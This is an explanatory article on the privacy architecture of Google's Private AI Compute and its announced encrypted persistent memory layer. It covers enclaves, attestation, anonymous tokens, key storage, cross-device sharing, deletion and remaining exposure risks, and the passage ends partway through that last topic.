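# Google's encrypted server-side memory for Private AI Compute

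## What did Google announce in September 2026?

On 23 September 2026, Google announced that it would add a memory to Private AI Compute, its system for running its Gemini AI models in the cloud on personal data that Google says only the user can read. Until then, the system had erased everything about a user at the end of each task. The new memory, which Google calls the persistent memory layer, is encrypted storage on Google's servers. It is meant to make information from one session available in the next, even if the user has switched devices.

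Google's Private AI Compute team announced the new memory layer in *Advancing Private AI Compute with secure, server-side memory* (2026), a post on the blog of Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory. The team said it aims to provide on-device privacy, the protection that data has when it never leaves the phone, for memory at cloud scale. Pogorelec's *Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (2026), an article for the security news site Help Net Security, quoted the team as saying the layer would "function like a secure digital vault in the cloud".

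In outline, the vault would give each user a separate encrypted database. When a Gemini model needs something from the database, the user's device would open an encrypted connection to an enclave, a part of a cloud computer that hardware seals off from the computer's operator. Software inside the enclave would decrypt the data, process the request, save any new context and encrypt everything again. Pogorelec reports Google's claim that the keys stay exclusively on users' devices. Taken literally, that claim is incomplete, because the enclave can't decrypt the data unless the device supplies the key, or something that serves the same function, for the length of the request.

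Google also released an updated technical brief, a tamper-proof public record of the software on its servers, and the results of an independent audit with the announcement. It invited privacy researchers to examine the architecture, the security proofs and the procedures for verifying the servers. When the service launched in 2025, Google was already publishing fingerprints of its server software and had already commissioned an outside review, which appeared as *Public Report* (2025) by NCC Group, a security consultancy.

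### Why the cloud version kept nothing

Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), the technical brief for the original launch, explains why Google would send such data to the cloud at all. Google wants assistants that use a person's current task, surroundings and upcoming commitments to anticipate what they need. This requires very private data, such as audio context, end-to-end encrypted messages and whatever is on the screen. Phones have traditionally processed such data themselves, so it never had to leave the device. But the largest models need more computing power than a phone has, so Google built a part of its cloud that it said would give the data the same protection as the phone.

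Private AI Compute tried to provide that protection partly by being stateless, meaning that it held no user data once a request or session had ended. Google called this property "ephemeral by design" and listed it first among its protections against insiders who abuse their access. An attacker who got into the system could not read past conversations because the system no longer had them.

This is a strong argument that needs very little cryptography, but it no longer applies once the memory layer is in use. The layer is a larger change than the image of a vault suggests, because Google's servers will then hold past data, possibly years of it, and its safety will depend on the encryption and on who can get at the keys.

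Google accepts the change because a stateless system has only the information the device sends with each request. A phone can attach the relevant background each time, but the user's laptop doesn't have that background. One common remedy is a saved list of facts and preferences about the user. According to Pogorelec, Google considers such lists a workaround that does not give an assistant enough context for continuous help. For example, a list might record that someone has bought a bookcase and likes short answers, but it would probably not record that she stopped at step seven because a side panel was upside down.

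The point is plausible, though Pogorelec reports no test comparing the two approaches, and Google has a product to promote. A record detailed enough to resume a half-finished job also contains far more about a person than a list of preferences does, so an encryption failure would expose more.

### Two examples and no product yet

Google gave two examples of how the memory could be used. In one, a person views assembly instructions through smart glasses and later opens them on a laptop. In the other, a person moves a conversation between a mobile device and the web without starting again. Pogorelec states that Google presented both as examples of what the architecture could make possible, not as available features, and gives no release date for either.

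The main dates, from the launch of the service to the present, are these:

- 11 November 2025: Google launches Private AI Compute, still without a memory. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, names the first two features to use it, both on Google's Pixel phones. Magic Cue, which offers suggestions at moments when they might be useful, becomes more timely on the Pixel 10. The Recorder app can summarise transcripts in more languages.
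- 23 September 2026: Google announces the persistent memory layer.
- 7 October 2026: Google introduces AISeal, an enclave on the Android phone itself. Ang and Jiang (2026), in *Android's Next-Gen Enclave for On-Device AI*, describe it as a vault for personal data that should hold even if an attacker takes over the phone's whole operating system. It is separate from the cloud memory.
- 10 November 2026: Google releases a batch of new Pixel features. The summary by Fajardo (2026), in *Pixel 10 with Gemini Intelligence, custom widgets, and more*, does not list the memory layer among them.
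- 12 November 2026: Google opens pre-orders for smart glasses with Gemini, which Izadi (2026), in *See our intelligent eyewear lineup and pre-order your pair*, presents as a joint effort with Samsung and two eyewear brands, Warby Parker and Gentle Monster.
- Early December 2026: no announced product appears to use the memory.

The glasses are the most telling entry because Google's first example depends on them. In *Google smart glasses privacy features cover wearers and the people around them*, Pogorelec (2026) reported in November that Private AI Compute "has not reached the glasses yet". So the assembly instructions example lacks both the memory and the platform it is supposed to run on. The Pixel release is weaker evidence, because a short summary can leave things out and Google could in principle enable the memory for an existing feature without advertising it. Still, ten weeks after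 the announcement, the persistent memory layer looks like a published design that no product uses yet.

The underlying service, Private AI Compute, has been in use for a year. Yagnik, a Google vice president, wrote at the launch that data in it would be accessible to no one except the user, "not even Google". NCC Group, which reviewed the service from outside, was more cautious. The Hacker News, a security news site, quoted its conclusion that Google had robustly limited the risk of exposure unless Google, as a whole organisation, decided otherwise. A company-wide decision is a different threat from a rogue employee, and the difference matters more once the servers store data that someone might want to retrieve later.

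### Encryption, enclaves and attestation

Google's promise rests on a handful of techniques, most of them older than AI assistants.

Encryption scrambles data so that nobody can read it without the key, a long number that is practically impossible to guess. In ordinary cloud storage, the company often encrypts its disks and keeps the keys itself, so a thief who steals a disk can't read the data, but the company can. Google plans to leave the keys on users' devices, which tries to prevent Google from reading the data too.

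Where the data is at a given moment also matters. Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer*, a guide from an AI company that sells protected cloud services, distinguishes three states:

- At rest, data sits on a disk. If someone leaves an encrypted laptop on a train, the finder gets a laptop and no documents.
- In transit, data crosses a network. A shopper who types a card number into a web page over café Wi-Fi relies on encryption between the browser and the shop.
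- In use, a program is working on the data. Payroll software cannot add up salaries that are still scrambled, so it normally has the plain figures in the computer's working memory while it runs.

Encryption has long been routine for data at rest and in transit, but data in use has traditionally been exposed to the operating system and to anyone with privileged access to the machine. Data in use sits in working memory, the fast temporary storage that a computer uses while a program runs, which is unrelated to the assistant's "memory" that Google announced. According to Pogorelec, Google's glasses encrypt data on the glasses and on its way to the phone or the cloud. Private AI Compute is Google's protection for data in use, but it has not yet come to the glasses.

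An enclave uses hardware to close the gap. *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, from the American research organisation RAND, uses the more formal name, trusted execution environment. It describes an isolated area whose contents the hardware encrypts before they go into working memory and decrypts only when a computation needs them. The isolation should hold even if an attacker controls the operating system. An enclave is like a polling booth in a school hall, where the school provides the space and electricity but cannot see how anyone votes.

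Part of Private AI Compute relies on enclave technology from the chipmaker AMD. In its coverage of the launch, the technology news site SiliconANGLE (2025) explained that this technology divides a server's working memory into encrypted segments, each readable only by the virtual machine that uses it. A virtual machine is a simulated computer, and one physical server can run many of them. The server operator's software for managing the virtual machines gets only scrambled data. SiliconANGLE concluded that Google therefore cannot view users' data. NCC Group made a weaker claim about the system as a whole.

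None of this helps a user whose phone has connected to the wrong machine, because an ordinary server could present itself as an enclave and read everything it received. The standard defence is remote attestation, in which a server provides signed evidence of its hardware and software for another machine to check. In a typical scheme, the server's hardware takes a fingerprint of the software as it loads and signs the fingerprint with a key that an impostor does not have. The other machine checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with an approved value, and disconnects if either check fails. Google says that devices go through a check of this kind before sending any personal data to Private AI Compute.

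Attestation can establish that a server runs a particular program, but not that the program treats data properly. Similarly, an unbroken seal on a medicine bottle is good evidence that the contents are what the factory put in, but somebody has to test the medicine to find out whether it works. The public software record and the audit therefore matter to the September announcement. The record ties the program on the server to a published fingerprint, and an auditor can examine what that program does.

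Even a correct program in a genuine enclave can leak information through side channels, such as timing, message size or other behaviour, without exposing the content itself. Similarly, a neighbour who notices that a house has been dark for a week can guess that the family is away without opening their letters. On a computer, the clue may be as slight as a change in a chip's power consumption. SiliconANGLE notes that AMD's technology includes some defences against side-channel attacks.

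The Hacker News reports that NCC Group has already found a timing side channel in Private AI Compute, in the relay that hides users' network addresses from Google. Under certain conditions, an attacker could have used it to unmask users. Google rated the risk as low because so many people use the system at once that matching a query to a person would be hard. That reasoning applied to a service that kept nothing between sessions, and a database that the same person opens every day for years could give an observer much more to compare.

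## How does Private AI Compute answer a single request?

Suppose a patient records a doctor's appointment on a Pixel phone and asks the Recorder app for a summary. The phone sends the transcript to Private AI Compute. Google needs proof that the request comes from a genuine phone, because otherwise anyone could use its expensive AI chips for free. An ordinary login would attach a name to the transcript, so Google splits the job. The server that checks the phone's credentials never gets the transcript, and the servers that process the transcript are not supposed to have the patient's identity.

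NCC Group described the route after reviewing the system between April and September 2025, so Google may have changed some details since. These are the parties that handle the request:

| Party | What it can read | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Google's token server | The phone's certificates and a disguised token | The transcript, and the token in its final form |
| Relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly | The phone's network address, and the size and timing of the encrypted traffic | The transcript and the summary |
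| Frontend server | The transcript, and the summary on its way back | The phone's network address and the user's identity |
| Orchestration servers | The transcript and the summary | The same |
| Model servers | The transcript and the summary | The same |
| Safety filter | The summary | The same |

In the last four rows, "can read" refers to the software on the servers. Google says its staff cannot look inside them. The transcript alone may also identify the patient, for instance if the doctor greets her by name. NCC Group considers that unavoidable in any service of this kind.

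### A token that Google can sign but not recognise

A Pixel phone leaves the factory with a certificate in a protected part of its hardware. When the phone first contacts Google's token server, the server sends it a random number with a timestamp, signed with Google's key. The phone checks the signature, then uses its built-in certificate to sign a new set of certificates that contains the number. The number is new each time, so an impostor can't reuse an old response. The server also checks that the device has not requested too many tokens.

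At this point Google can tell which device is asking. A blind signature keeps Google from linking that device to the transcript it later sends. If the server handed out an ordinary numbered ticket, Google could record the number next to the device and look it up when the ticket came back with the transcript. A blind signature works like an envelope lined with carbon paper. An official signs the outside, the signature goes through to a slip inside, and the owner takes the slip out. The official can later confirm the signature but did not see the slip when signing it.

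According to NCC Group, Google uses a scheme called Blind RSA, which does the same thing with arithmetic. In a toy version, Google publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps 7 secret. To sign a number, Google raises it to the seventh power and divides by 33, and the remainder is the signature. To check a signature, anyone can cube it and divide by 33, and the remainder should be the number that Google signed.

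1. The phone picks a token, 5, and a random disguise, 2. It cubes the disguise to get 8, multiplies 5 by 8 to get 40, and divides by 33. The remainder is 7, and the phone sends Google the 7.
2. Google signs the 7. The result is 28, which it sends back.
3. The phone divides 28 by its disguise, 2, and gets 14.
4. Later, the phone presents the token 5 with the signature 14. The cube of 14 is 2,744, which leaves 5 when divided by 33, so the signature is valid.

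This works because Google's secret signing step reverses cubing, so it turns the cubed disguise back into the original disguise, which the phone can then divide out. In general, for a token *m*, a disguise *r*, a public exponent *e*, a secret exponent *d* and a public modulus *n*, (*m* × *r*^*e*)^*d* leaves the same remainder as *m*^*d* × *r* when divided by *n*.

Google's records list 7 and 28 next to the device, while the token that comes back is 5 with the signature 14. Google can't match them, because other tokens could also have produced the 7. For example, a phone with the token 13 and the disguise 4 would have sent the same number. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret exponent as easily as with 33. The mathematics hides only the numbers, though. If a request arrives just after a phone has collected a token, the timing may still reveal which phone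 sent it.

The phone goes through this exchange twice. The first token gets it past the relay. For the second, it includes a number from its encrypted session with Google's frontend server, which presumably stops anyone from using the token in another session. NCC Group writes that the phone has to negotiate again for every new prompt, but Google calls its tokens "cacheable", meaning a phone can store them for later. Perhaps the phone can store the relay token but not the session token. The difference matters a little for privacy, because using one token for several requests would link them.

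### Through the relay

The phone sends its traffic through a relay run by Cloudflare or Fastly, two companies that carry traffic for many websites. The relay checks the token and a connection key that the phone got from the token server, then opens a tunnel to Google using MASQUE, a method for passing traffic through an intermediary. Google receives the traffic from the relay and does not get the phone's own internet address, which could link the transcript to the patient even though the token is anonymous.

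The relay company, by contrast, has the address but can't read the traffic, because the phone and Google's frontend server have encrypted it with keys that the relay doesn't hold. The sender's anonymity depends on the two companies keeping their records separate. NCC Group found that Google and the relay company could identify a sender by working together, although the relay company would break its contract by helping.

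Google also counts the relay as a defence against an attacker who has already got past all the other defences. An attacker who controlled a server would still have to pick out one person's transcript from everyone else's. Google describes singling out a transcript this way as "computationally infeasible" in its brief, but NCC Group's findings on timing don't support so strong a claim.

### From the frontend server to the model

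Inside the tunnel, the phone and the frontend server use Oak Session, an open-source library from Google, to set up an encrypted session. Oak Session builds on Noise, a public framework for protocols that let two parties agree on encryption keys. In the protocol Google uses, both sides create new keys for the session and combine them into a shared secret. This provides forward secrecy, which means that an attacker who recorded the traffic and later stole the server's long-term key still couldn't decrypt the recording.

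The phone must also confirm that it has reached the right server. Its software contains a public key, and only a server that has passed attestation inside Google can use the matching private key, so the phone relies on Google's internal systems to verify the server. The frontend server also checks that the phone and the app are legitimate. NCC Group does not explain how it can do this without identifying the phone, though the second anonymous token may make this possible.

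Software in the frontend server's enclave decrypts the transcript that the phone encrypted, reformats it for the next servers and encrypts it again. Google sends it to those servers over its own protocol, Application Layer Transport Security (ALTS), which protects connections between servers much as HTTPS protects a browser's connection to a website. Each server creates a key pair when it starts and includes the public key in its attestation report. The frontend server can therefore encrypt the transcript so that only an enclave running the expected software can decrypt it.

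The phone itself checks only the frontend server, which checks the next server, an arrangement Google calls transitive trust. A single compromised frontend server would be serious because it has the transcript in readable form and controls where it is sent.

An orchestration server then picks a group of model servers, where Gemini writes the summary. The summary returns to the orchestration server, which passes it to a safety filter. The filter checks it against Google's policies and looks for copyrighted material before the summary goes back to the phone.

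According to NCC Group, Google's documentation lists only three programs that process raw user data, which run on the frontend, orchestration and model servers. The safety filter is not among them. The distinction between raw data and a summary may matter little to the patient, because a good summary of her appointment contains the diagnosis.

### Two kinds of protected server

The frontend server, the orchestration servers and the safety filter run on ordinary processors (CPUs). Google protects them with SEV-SNP, AMD's memory encryption for virtual machines, so the company that runs the servers is not the one that made the encryption.

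Gemini runs on Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), Google's own AI chips. Google designs the chip, builds the server and operates it, so the chip designer and the server operator are no longer separate. The model also has to process the transcript unencrypted. Methods for computing on encrypted data exist, but NCC Group says they can handle only simple tasks, such as producing a digital signature, and that running a modern AI model takes millions to billions of times more computation. Whoever builds the AI chip could therefore add a hidden way to copy the data out.

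Google says in its brief that the hardened TPU platform has privacy and security properties "comparable to a typical TEE" (trusted execution environment, or enclave). It also says it extended its Titanium security hardware to TPUs with the sixth generation, Trillium, to meet the needs of Private AI Compute. The platform runs only software that has passed attestation, and Titan, a Google security chip, is the root of trust for those checks.

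It is hard to tell how much "comparable" covers. The brief's list of measures against privileged access describes hardware isolation and encrypted memory for CPUs, but a ban on running arbitrary commands for TPUs. A ban can be very effective, but it is a different kind of protection because it depends on Google having closed every way in. The LessWrong essay *private ai clouds are the future of inference* found little public information about how Google had extended confidential computing (hardware protection for data in use) to TPUs.

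Google has since announced the TPU 8tx, a system that combines the AI chip from its existing TPU 8t with AMD host processors. Its chief technologist introduced the system on 9 November 2026 in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026). According to TechRadar's *Google turned to AMD Epyc, not its own Axion chips*, AMD's encryption works with the TPU to extend the protected area from the host to the AI chip. The system checks each AI chip's identity and security settings before giving it direct access to protected memory.

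AMD claims that the protection can cover prompts, intermediate results and the model, both in the host's memory and on the way to the AI chip, according to EconoTimes' *Google Taps Fifth-Generation AMD EPYC CPUs for Its Confidential TPU 8tx System* (2026). While the TPU is computing, hardware isolation provides the protection. TechRadar notes that important security details remain unpublished.

*AMD expands leadership at the foundation of AI* (Gibson, 2026) quotes Mark Lohmeyer, a Google Cloud vice president, as saying that the newly announced system brings hardware-enforced confidential computing to cloud TPUs "for the first time". Taken literally, this means the TPUs behind Private AI Compute in 2025 did not have it. But Lohmeyer was promoting a product for cloud customers and may not have had Google's internal servers in mind. His remark is a reason to read "comparable" cautiously, but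 it doesn't establish what the hardened TPU platform can do.

There is no sign so far that Private AI Compute uses the TPU 8tx. Neither Gibson nor EconoTimes mentions the service, and Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, lists the system as "coming soon" for regulated businesses and governments. Moving Gemini's private workloads to it would put another company's hardware around the model servers, but the patient would still depend on Google for the chip that processes her transcript.

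### Keeping people out and data in

Much of the protection on both kinds of server comes from actions that Google has made impossible or forbidden. Large companies often have a "break glass" procedure that lets engineers override access controls in an emergency. According to Google's brief, Private AI Compute has no such exception for user data. It also has no shell access, so an administrator would have no prompt on a running server at which to type a command to copy the patient's transcript.

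NCC Group describes one set of permissions that applies while the service is loading and a stricter set that replaces it once the service is running. Engineers still need to repair machines, but Google says that entering the repair state requires a fresh installation, so an engineer can't use it to reach data on a live server. NCC Group found the rules appropriate but did not test how Google had implemented them.

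Data can also get out without anyone trying to take it. Server software constantly produces logs and monitoring reports, and a program that crashes may save a copy of its working memory for engineers to study. That copy could contain the whole transcript. Google's policy is that nothing leaves by default, with specific exceptions for different kinds of data:

- Google has disabled full memory copies after a crash in the live versions of the programs.
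- Google removes variable text from log messages wherever the software handles user data. A message might keep the words "could not summarise recording", which a programmer wrote in advance, but lose the recording's title.
- For usage statistics, Google says it receives only anonymous totals, which separate enclaves calculate from the individual records.

The default ban on outgoing data has exceptions because the programs need other Google services to do their work. NCC Group reviewed more than 370 such connections across the frontend, orchestration and model servers and found few that obviously affected privacy. Google's team acknowledged that the lists of permitted connections guard mainly against accidents, because a malicious program could ignore them. Attestation is meant to keep such a program off the servers.

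### What "ephemeral" promised

The bans protect the transcript while it is on the servers. In the stateless design of 2025, it was meant to stay there only briefly, and Google promised to erase everything, including the transcript and the summary. NCC Group adds that the servers hold user data only in working memory, never on disk.

The phone negotiated a new session for each prompt, so NCC Group concluded that Google could not normally tell whether two requests came from the same user. If the patient asked for another summary after a follow-up appointment, Google could not link the two visits unless the transcripts or unusual patterns of use connected them.

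An assistant with a memory can't work this way. Google has to store some of the patient's data after the first appointment, and its servers have to find it again after the second.

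## How is the memory stored, unlocked and shared between devices?

According to Pogorelec, an enclave decrypts data from the user's database only while it works on a request, then encrypts everything again.

Between requests, the database needs cheaper storage than an enclave. In *Opal*, a research design for this kind of memory, Kaviani, Ozdarendeli and colleagues (2026) note that the protected working memory of enclaves is limited and expensive, so a growing collection of personal data ends up on ordinary cloud disks, which the provider controls and can copy.

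Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind. The team writes that an unnamed major AI provider is considering the techniques for a memory system with millions of users. Opal therefore shows only how Google's memory could work.

In Opal, each user has two encrypted databases on disk. One contains the text, cut into equal-sized pieces. The other contains, for each piece, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so a search for "bookcase" can also find a note about shelves. A small index of people, dates and projects stays inside the enclave while the user is active.

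### From the glasses to the laptop

Suppose the person in Google's assembly instructions example is a woman building a bookcase, and she gets stuck on a side panel at step seven. Suppose also that her laptop and the phone paired with her glasses both already have the key to her database.

| Stage | Readable text | Encrypted data | Usable key |
|---|---|---|---|
| She has not asked anything yet | None on Google's servers | Her database, on Google's disks | On her phone and laptop |
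| She asks about the panel | Her question, on the glasses and phone | The database on disk, and the question on its way to Google | On both devices, with a copy on its way to the enclave |
| The enclave opens the database | Her question and the relevant records, in the enclave | The database on disk | On both devices and in the enclave |
| Gemini answers | The question, records and answer, on the model servers and the servers that pass them along | The database on disk, and the traffic between the servers | On both devices and in the enclave |
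| The enclave saves her progress | The new record, until the enclave has encrypted it | The updated database on disk, and the answer on its way to her phone | On both devices, and in the enclave until it erases its copy |
| She asks the laptop where she was | The "step seven" record, on the servers and then on the laptop | The database on disk | On both devices and again in the enclave |

The last column assumes that the device sends the enclave a usable key. The fourth row assumes that Google still runs Gemini on separate model servers, as it did in 2025. If so, her records travel over an encrypted connection from the enclave that opened the database to the model servers, which decrypt them for Gemini. The database key doesn't have to go with them. Opal also uses separate enclaves to manage the databases and run the language model.

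The step in the fifth row can fail. Opal keeps the user's index in the enclave during a session and writes an encrypted copy to disk only when it removes the user from the enclave's memory. If the server crashes before then, the system may lose the latest changes, and the laptop might resume at step four. Saving a copy after every request would be safer but slower, and keeping everyone's index loaded would be impractical. Opal pads each saved copy to 64 mebibytes, so a million users would need about 67 terabytes.

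### Can the keys stay "exclusively" on the device?

The caption to Google's diagram, which Pogorelec reproduces, contains the phrase "device-derived encryption keys". This is a weaker claim than saying the keys are held only on devices, because a key derived from a secret on a phone can still be sent to a server.

The phone and the server create new keys for each encrypted session, but the enclave must read records that it encrypted in earlier sessions. The current session's key can't decrypt those records, so some key has to last from one session to the next. In the cycle that Pogorelec describes, the enclave decrypts the records, though the phone could instead download them and decrypt them itself.

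In Kaviani and colleagues' Opal, the user's device sends a long-lived secret with every request. The enclave runs it through a key derivation function, a formula that turns one secret into several keys. The same secret always produces the same keys, so nobody has to store them, and an attacker who gets one of the keys can't work back to the secret. One key is used to encrypt the databases and another to detect changes to them.

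A device could instead run the formula itself and send only the encryption key. If the enclave's software then leaked that key, an attacker could open the current database but could not derive other keys from the same secret, such as a replacement the user switches to later.

Another option is key wrapping, which means encrypting one key with another. The system picks a random key for the database, and each device keeps a separate key that unlocks the database key. Android already combines derivation and wrapping elsewhere. *Encrypt/decrypt the private key with AES-256-GCM* (Wang, 2023), a change to Android's code, derives a wrapping key from a secret and a fresh random number, then uses it to encrypt a private key. For Google's memory, the phone could unwrap the database key and pass it to the enclave through the encrypted session.

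In all of these arrangements, the enclave has a usable key while it works. "Exclusively" makes sense as a claim about storage, meaning that Google's servers have no usable key between requests. Users would still rely on the enclave's software to erase the key and never send it elsewhere.

Pogorelec does not report when the enclave erases the key. Google promised in its 2025 brief to discard user data when a session ends. If the same rule covers keys, the key could stay in the enclave until then, which may be much longer than a single request takes.

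Opal suggests why a designer might want that. It answers a query in 2.32 seconds, but it uses the same encryption key again when it moves the user's index to disk, which may happen well after the last answer. The enclave must therefore keep the key until the index is on disk, or get it again for the move.

Storing keys on the phone also makes it a more valuable target. Malicious software that took over the phone could use the key to request old memories, and the cloud enclave might be unable to distinguish those requests from the owner's. AISeal, the enclave on Android phones, could help and would be a natural place to store the cloud key, although Google introduced it to protect data on the phone. Ang and Jiang describe databases in encrypted local storage inside AISeal, with controls designed to let only the final answer out to the main operating system.

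### Giving a second device access

Pogorelec does not describe how the laptop would first get its key, or what happens when a user loses a device or deletes a memory. Standard techniques and Google's other products show the options.

Wrapping lets several devices share a database without sharing all their secrets. Suppose the database key is 7391 and the phone's own key is 2846. Adding them digit by digit, and dropping any carried tens, gives 9137. If the laptop's key is 5502, the same method gives 2893. Google can store both results because it can't recover the database key from them without one of the devices' keys. Each device subtracts its own key from its result in the same way to get 7391, so the database needs to be encrypted only once. Real systems use a strong cipher instead of addition.

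Public-key encryption lets the phone share the database key with the laptop without learning the laptop's secret key. The laptop creates a pair of keys and gives the phone the public one, which can lock the database key but not unlock it. If the phone receives the public key through Google's servers, a dishonest server could substitute its own, and the phone would lock the database key for the server instead of the laptop. The phone can avoid this by scanning a code on the laptop's screen, since the public key then doesn't pass through the server.

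Google's Chrome browser has a similar arrangement for synchronising data. Chromium (2020), the open-source project behind Chrome, publishes the message format for a "trusted vault" that stores a wrapped key for each member. Each entry also has a version number and a field called "member_proof", presumably evidence that someone with access to the vault approved the member. The assistant's memory may use a different design.

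*MemTrust* (Zhou, Ustiugov and colleagues, 2026) proposes deriving a separate key for each device from a master key that the user controls. The enclave would also check each device's attestation before releasing any memories to it. Users would not have to manage a separate encryption key on every device, but it would be critical that the master key is never lost or leaked. Two of the researchers work for Supermem AI, so they may have a commercial interest in such a system.

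A user's devices need to share the current state of the database as well as the key. In Opal, the user's device counts its requests, and the enclave rejects any request whose number isn't higher than the last one it accepted. The count is meant to catch a server that presents an old copy of the database, but if the phone has reached request 57 and the laptop is still at 12, the enclave will also reject the laptop's next request. Kaviani and colleagues treat all of a user's devices as one and leave their coordination as a separate problem, which Google has to solve for its bookcase example to work.

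Google's second example, moving a conversation between a mobile device and the web, may be harder. A browser can store a key, but the user may erase it when she clears her browsing data, and she would not want to leave it on a shared computer. The browser also downloads the page's code from Google at each visit. Google could in principle send one user a version that copies her key, which would be harder for outsiders to notice than a change to software that everyone installs. Asking the phone to approve each web session would reduce the risk on shared computers, but the page would still have access to whatever the user reads or types.

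### Losing every device

If a burglar takes both the phone and the laptop, and no other copy of the key exists, the woman loses her memory database too. Google still has the encrypted records but can't read them for her, even if she proves who she is. A password reset doesn't help, because it changes who can log in but not the encryption.

Most ways around this involve making another copy of the key in advance. She could print a recovery code, although many people would lose it or never print it. She could also wrap the key with something she remembers, such as her phone's unlock code, and let Google store the wrapped copy.

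But a six-digit code has only a million possible values, and a computer can try them all quickly. So the provider has to put the wrapped copy behind hardware that counts wrong guesses and stops responding after a few. The user depends on that hardware, because anyone who can bypass the counter can guess the code.

Google lists end-to-end encrypted backup among the foundations of Private AI Compute in its 2025 brief. Android backup is a relevant precedent because people must be able to recover its key after losing the original phone, which is when they need the backup most. The brief is evidence that Google has had to deal with key recovery, but it predates the memory layer and doesn't show that Google chose the same method here.

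A recovery copy also changes what "exclusively on users' devices" can mean, because Google's servers would then hold a wrapped key. That key is unusable by itself, but the user's privacy would depend on both her phone and how well Google protects the recovery system. Without a recovery copy, the claim is simpler, but someone who owns only one device may lose years of context if they lose it.

### Cutting off a stolen phone

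A screen lock may keep a thief from using the key. If the lock fails, Google could refuse to serve the phone. The token server described by NCC Group identifies a device before giving it an anonymous token, so it could stop giving tokens to a phone reported stolen. Tokens already on the phone might keep working for a while. This protection also depends on Google's servers enforcing the refusal, because the thief still has a key that can unlock the database.

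Google could also delete the phone's wrapped copy of the database key. In the numerical example, it would erase 9137 and keep 2893 for the laptop. But if the phone has already unwrapped the key, it may still have 7391 in its memory even after the deletion.

The stronger remedy is to change the database key. The laptop would create a new key, wrap it for the remaining devices and send both keys to the enclave, which would decrypt the records with the old key and re-encrypt them with the new one. This could take some time for a large database. A quicker option is to use the new key only for new records, but a thief who has the old key and gets hold of the encrypted data could still read the old ones.

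Chrome's synchronisation has to deal with both versions. Its trusted vault numbers its keys by "epoch" and has a message for proving a change to a new one. In a comment elsewhere in the code, Chromium developers explain that each piece of encrypted data is labelled with its key's name because a user may change her passphrase at any time. After a change, Chrome makes "a best effort" to encrypt everything again. That may be acceptable for a routine change, but it gives weak assurance after a theft, when the user needs to know whether the old key still opens any records.

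In Opal, the user's devices share one secret, so a thief who extracts it from a phone has the same access as the user's laptop. The user would have to replace the secret everywhere and re-encrypt both databases, but this wouldn't protect data the thief had already read.

### Deleting a memory

The easiest thing to delete is the whole memory. If users destroy every copy of the key, including any recovery copy, the database becomes unreadable even if Google keeps it on backup disks for years. They therefore don't have to trust Google to find and wipe every copy of the database.

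Deleting one memory is harder if the whole database uses the same key. A user may want the assistant to forget a medical appointment but keep a memory about a bookcase. Zhou and colleagues give each document, conversation or fact its own key and delete an item by destroying its key, a method called crypto-shredding. Deletion is almost instant, but a system with billions of entries then needs a large database just for the keys.

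The small keys must also be random. If the enclave can derive the appointment's key from the user's master secret, it can derive the key again after the key is destroyed. And if Google has an old backup of the wrapped keys, the master key could still unlock the deleted one. It's difficult to prove that no copy of a key exists anywhere, so although Zhou and colleagues call their method verifiable, a user can at most check that the software should have erased the key and that its design prevents copies.

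Old memories may also disappear without anyone deleting them. Kaviani and colleagues size Opal's store for roughly a year of data and give each item a lifetime, measured in operations rather than days. This lifetime is *N* / (*w* × *c* × (1 + (1 − *w*) × ln *K*)), where *N* is the number of pieces the store should hold, *w* is the share of operations that add data, *c* is the number of pieces each addition creates, *K* is the number of pieces a search selects and ln is the natural logarithm.

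Suppose the store should hold 100,000 pieces, half of all operations are additions, and each addition creates two pieces. The store gains an average of one piece per operation, so each piece could stay for 100,000 operations if nobody searched for it. But a search renews the lifetime of the pieces it retrieves, so the store would overfill if the lifetime stayed that long. If each search retrieves ten pieces, the formula shortens the lifetime to about 46,500 operations. A piece expires only if none of the user's searches retrieve it during that time.

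An assistant that no longer mentions an appointment may still have a record of it. Opal removes an expired item only when its data next happens to enter the enclave, so the encrypted record may stay on disk for some time after it expires. MemTrust moves some fading memories to compressed "cold storage", from which the system can still recover them.

Summaries also make deletion harder. Opal periodically condenses recent records into a new entry to keep important decisions and long-running projects after the details expire. If the appointment led to a summary that mentions her diabetes treatment, deleting the original recording leaves the diagnosis in the summary. A delete button that works as most people expect would also have to find the summary and perhaps rewrite it without the deleted information.

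### When every device is offline

If only the user's devices have keys, the assistant can't open the user's memory while all of those devices are switched off or out of coverage. If Google's servers received an email for the user during that time, they couldn't look up what the user had said about the sender.

An enclave can avoid this limit by using its own key. Keystone's *Data-Sealing*, the documentation for an open-source enclave system, describes a storage key bound to a particular processor, the security software running on it, and the enclave. After a restart, the same enclave on the same processor can derive the key again and decrypt its files without anyone's phone. Google could use such a key to let the assistant work overnight, but then users' devices would no longer hold the only keys.

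MemTrust has background workers that periodically decrypt recent memories and combine them into longer-term knowledge. These workers need a key whenever they run, even if the user is asleep. Opal fits better with Google's claim because it maintains its memory store during ordinary requests, when the device has just supplied the secret.

The bookcase example poses no problem, because the woman has a device with her whenever she asks for help. But an assistant that detects a cancelled flight at three in the morning would have to reach one of her devices, or use a key she had left with an enclave before going to bed, to rebook the flight around her usual preferences.

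## How could stored memories still be exposed?

Google could write in its 2025 brief that attackers "cannot access past data", because the system kept none. Once the servers keep a database for each user, an intruder who obtains a user's key and a copy of that database can read everything in it, including records from months before the break-in.

An attacker could exploit what the encryption leaves visible, such as when the server opens a database, or capture the key while an enclave is using it. Either approach has a better chance than trying to break the encryption itself, which is unlikely to succeed.

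### Finding the same database again

Under the 2025 design, anonymous tokens and the relay separated the user's identity from her requests, and normally nothing linked one request to the next. Stored memory requires such a link, because the server has to find the right database among millions.

Pogorelec does not report what identifier Google uses to find a user's database. The user's account name would be the simplest, but it would tie every request to a named person and defeat the purpose of the anonymous tokens. A random number, or a label that the phone computes from its secret key, would not contain a name but would still have to lead to the same database at every session.

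Suppose the database's number is 4417. The phone can send this number inside the encrypted session, which hides it from the relay company but not from the enclave. If the database sits on ordinary disks, the enclave has to request a particular file from Google's storage system. An insider monitoring that system could then notice that someone opened database 4417 at 8:05 and again at 12:40, which would already be more than Google could normally learn in 2025.

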